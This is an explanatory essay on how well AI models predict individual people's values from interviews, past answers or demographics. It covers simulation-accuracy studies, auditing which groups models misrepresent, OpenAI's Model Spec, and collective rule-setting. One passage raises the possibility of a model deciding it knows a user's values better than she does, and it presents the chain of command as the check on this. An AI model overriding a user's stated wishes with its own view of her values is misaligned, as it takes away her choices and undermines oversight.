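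An earlier version of the study is often cited for a higher figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that simulations based on interviews were about 85 percent as accurate as people's own repeated answers, compared with about 70 percent for those based on demographics. Such accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because in the current version giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75 percent on the same measure, compared with 87 percent for interviews.

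A shorter interview might be nearly as good. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The full interviews contained direct answers to about a tenth of the survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four tenths.

Interviews did not help predict what people did when money was at stake. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with someone else, no simulation predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show which values a person expresses without showing how those values affect behaviour under different incentives. An assistant that relies on what its user says about her values could mispredict her behaviour in the same way.

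*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) later found a smaller gain when models predicted the answers of 500 long-term members of a Dutch survey panel. On average, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of a person's answers with no information about them, 50.7 percent with 34 background variables, and 53.1 percent when it also had a summary and a selection of their past answers. Those past answers came from one-off surveys on particular topics, which may have been less relevant to the test questions than Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys were.

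Demographics were more useful for predicting the whole sample's distribution of answers. The background variables reduced the distance between the predicted and real distributions by 29 percent, and adding past answers brought the total reduction to 42 percent. Some of this improvement may come simply from the variety that personal details introduce, since a model that answers the same question 500 times without them tends to repeat itself. Still, the results of Jia and colleagues fit the general pattern that demographics are better for describing a population than for predicting an individual member's answers.

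### Whether demographics add anything to known values

In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether demographics still help a model predict a person's survey answers once it has a description of their values. They chose 480 respondents to the World Values Survey, 40 from each of 12 countries. A language model summarised each person's answers in 13 areas, such as religion, migration and economics, and wrote a separate summary of their demographics. A model then used these summaries to fill in the questionnaire as that person. An answer counted as correct if it fell within the same range as the real one.

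| Information about values | Accuracy with demographics | Without demographics |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 areas | 90.78% | 90.54% |
| All areas except the one being tested | 57.4% | 54.8% |

In the top row, the summaries were based on the same answers the model had to reproduce, so demographics could add almost nothing. The bottom row is closer to the situation of an assistant that knows some of a user's values and has to guess others. There, demographics added 2.6 points, about half as much as Wang and colleagues gained by using their summaries instead of a plain list of the person's views. Demographics can therefore still help predict values a person hasn't described.

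### When a system knows nothing else

If a system knows a new user's country and age, it could use them to make a first guess at her values before she has said anything about them.

A guess at a person's values from their demographics will usually be poor. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites an analysis by Hu and Collier in which variables such as gender, age and education explained less than 10 percent of the variation in people's answers in most subjective tasks. Explaining even 10 percent would reduce the typical prediction error by only about 5 percent, because √0.9 is about 0.95. The sex difference Schwartz and Rubel found in how much people value power explains about 2.5 percent of the variation, which would reduce the error by little more than 1 percent.

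A poor guess does little harm if the system abandons it easily. Suppose 70 percent of people in the user's group believe that children should look after ageing parents at home. She asks for a list of care homes, and people who don't hold this belief are nine times as likely to ask for one. The probability that she holds it then falls from 70 percent to

0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9) ≈ 21 percent

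Her one request outweighed everything her demographics suggested. But if the system had first told her only about care at home, she might never have made that request, and the guess based on her demographics would have seemed correct.

A first guess based on demographics can also be worse than no guess. Occhipinti and colleagues found that adding a demographic profile to the prompt moved models' ratings towards those of majority groups but away from those of minority groups, even though the profile named the minority group. Someone who adds demographics to help a model represent minorities should check that doing so helps.

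OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, also relies mainly on what users say. The October 2026 version treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what a person values, but not the only one. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models must also understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants.

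This order of evidence seems right. The woman who asked for care homes may have been asking for a friend, which earlier conversations could reveal but her age and sex could not. Looking behind instructions is risky, though, because a model might decide that it knows what she values better than she does. OpenAI limits this risk by having models follow a chain of command, which sets out whose instructions apply and in what order. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

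The emphasis on instructions is not a sudden change, either. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and concluded in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the new one is similar to the old in both philosophy and practice.

### Finding out whom a model misrepresents

The stronger reason to keep demographic data is that auditors need them. If developers recorded only individual value profiles, they could find that a model serves some people badly without noticing that most of those people are poor, or Muslim, or from the same few countries.

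Wightman and colleagues found that models agreed more with richer and better educated Europeans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with Muslims was 0.035 below the overall average, and their average agreement with people in Bulgaria was 0.09 below that for Sweden. These differences are small, but they recur across many models. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 models and found that, when prompts mentioned no demographics, the models' judgements were closest to those of white, college-educated raters.

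An audit has to cover every group, including those the model already represents well. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested three models on 63 personas from the United States, Poland and China, then retrained each model on the five personas it represented worst. For the Polish model Bielik, this reduced the error by 16.8 percent and improved the representation of all five personas. But the worst-represented personas were now older Chinese people instead of older Americans, which an auditor who rechecked only the original five would have missed.

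None of these findings depends on why the groups' values differ. However, developers who want to correct a model would need to know whether a gap came only from differences in how people use a rating scale.

### Values that circumstances have shaped

Asking people what they value doesn't entirely avoid the causal question. A woman in a country where employers rarely promote women might say that power is unimportant to her, but answer differently if they promoted women as often as men. A careers assistant that recommends only junior jobs because of her answer would limit her options further, even though her limited options may be why she gave that answer.

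This is a serious objection, but showing that circumstances influenced her values isn't enough reason to disregard her answer, because circumstances influence everyone's values. A man in the same country may care about power partly because employers reward ambition in men. By the same reasoning, we would have to disregard his answer too, and eventually everyone's.

The causal question in this objection is what the woman would value if employers behaved differently, not if she were a man. An experiment could estimate how better chances of promotion affect women's values on average, but not how they would affect this particular woman's values.

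The assistant doesn't need to know this to help her. It can tell her about senior jobs as well as junior ones, explain what they involve and see what she chooses. If she still prefers a junior job, the assistant has a better reason than before to respect that preference. If she changes her mind, her earlier answer was a poor guide to what she would want with more options.

Models that represent whole populations can't adapt in this way, because their training data record answers given under past conditions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the World Values Survey can't follow changes in public opinion as they happen. If employers in that country started promoting women, a model trained on older surveys would still describe women as they were when few of them had a chance of promotion.

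### Letting people decide together

Even perfect information about everyone's values would not determine how a shared system should behave. Suppose 55 percent of users want an assistant to raise moral concerns about their plans without being asked, and 45 percent don't. Developers would still have to choose a default, even if their model reproduced these percentages exactly. They could ask the people affected to vote on the rule, or to discuss it and try to agree. The case for following the result is that those people had a say in it, not that it accurately measures their values.

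OpenAI has tried a limited version of this. *Collective alignment* (brainai-pro, 2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how AI should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, and used those views to help revise it. The participants were surveyed without deliberating together, and they could only advise, since OpenAI writes the Spec.

A thousand people is also a small sample of the world. If OpenAI had chosen them in proportion to each country's population, about 14 would have been Egyptian. The standard error for the share of Egyptians who favour a rule would be about 13 percentage points, so OpenAI could hardly tell a rule that most Egyptians support from one that most oppose.

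Demographics are useful here for checking who takes part. If older people are less likely to join an online discussion and tend to want different rules, the organisers can recruit more of them.

Discussion can also change what participants think, so the outcome may depend on who moderates, which facts the organisers present and who speaks first. Organisers can measure these effects by randomly assigning participants to different versions of the discussion and comparing the groups' votes.
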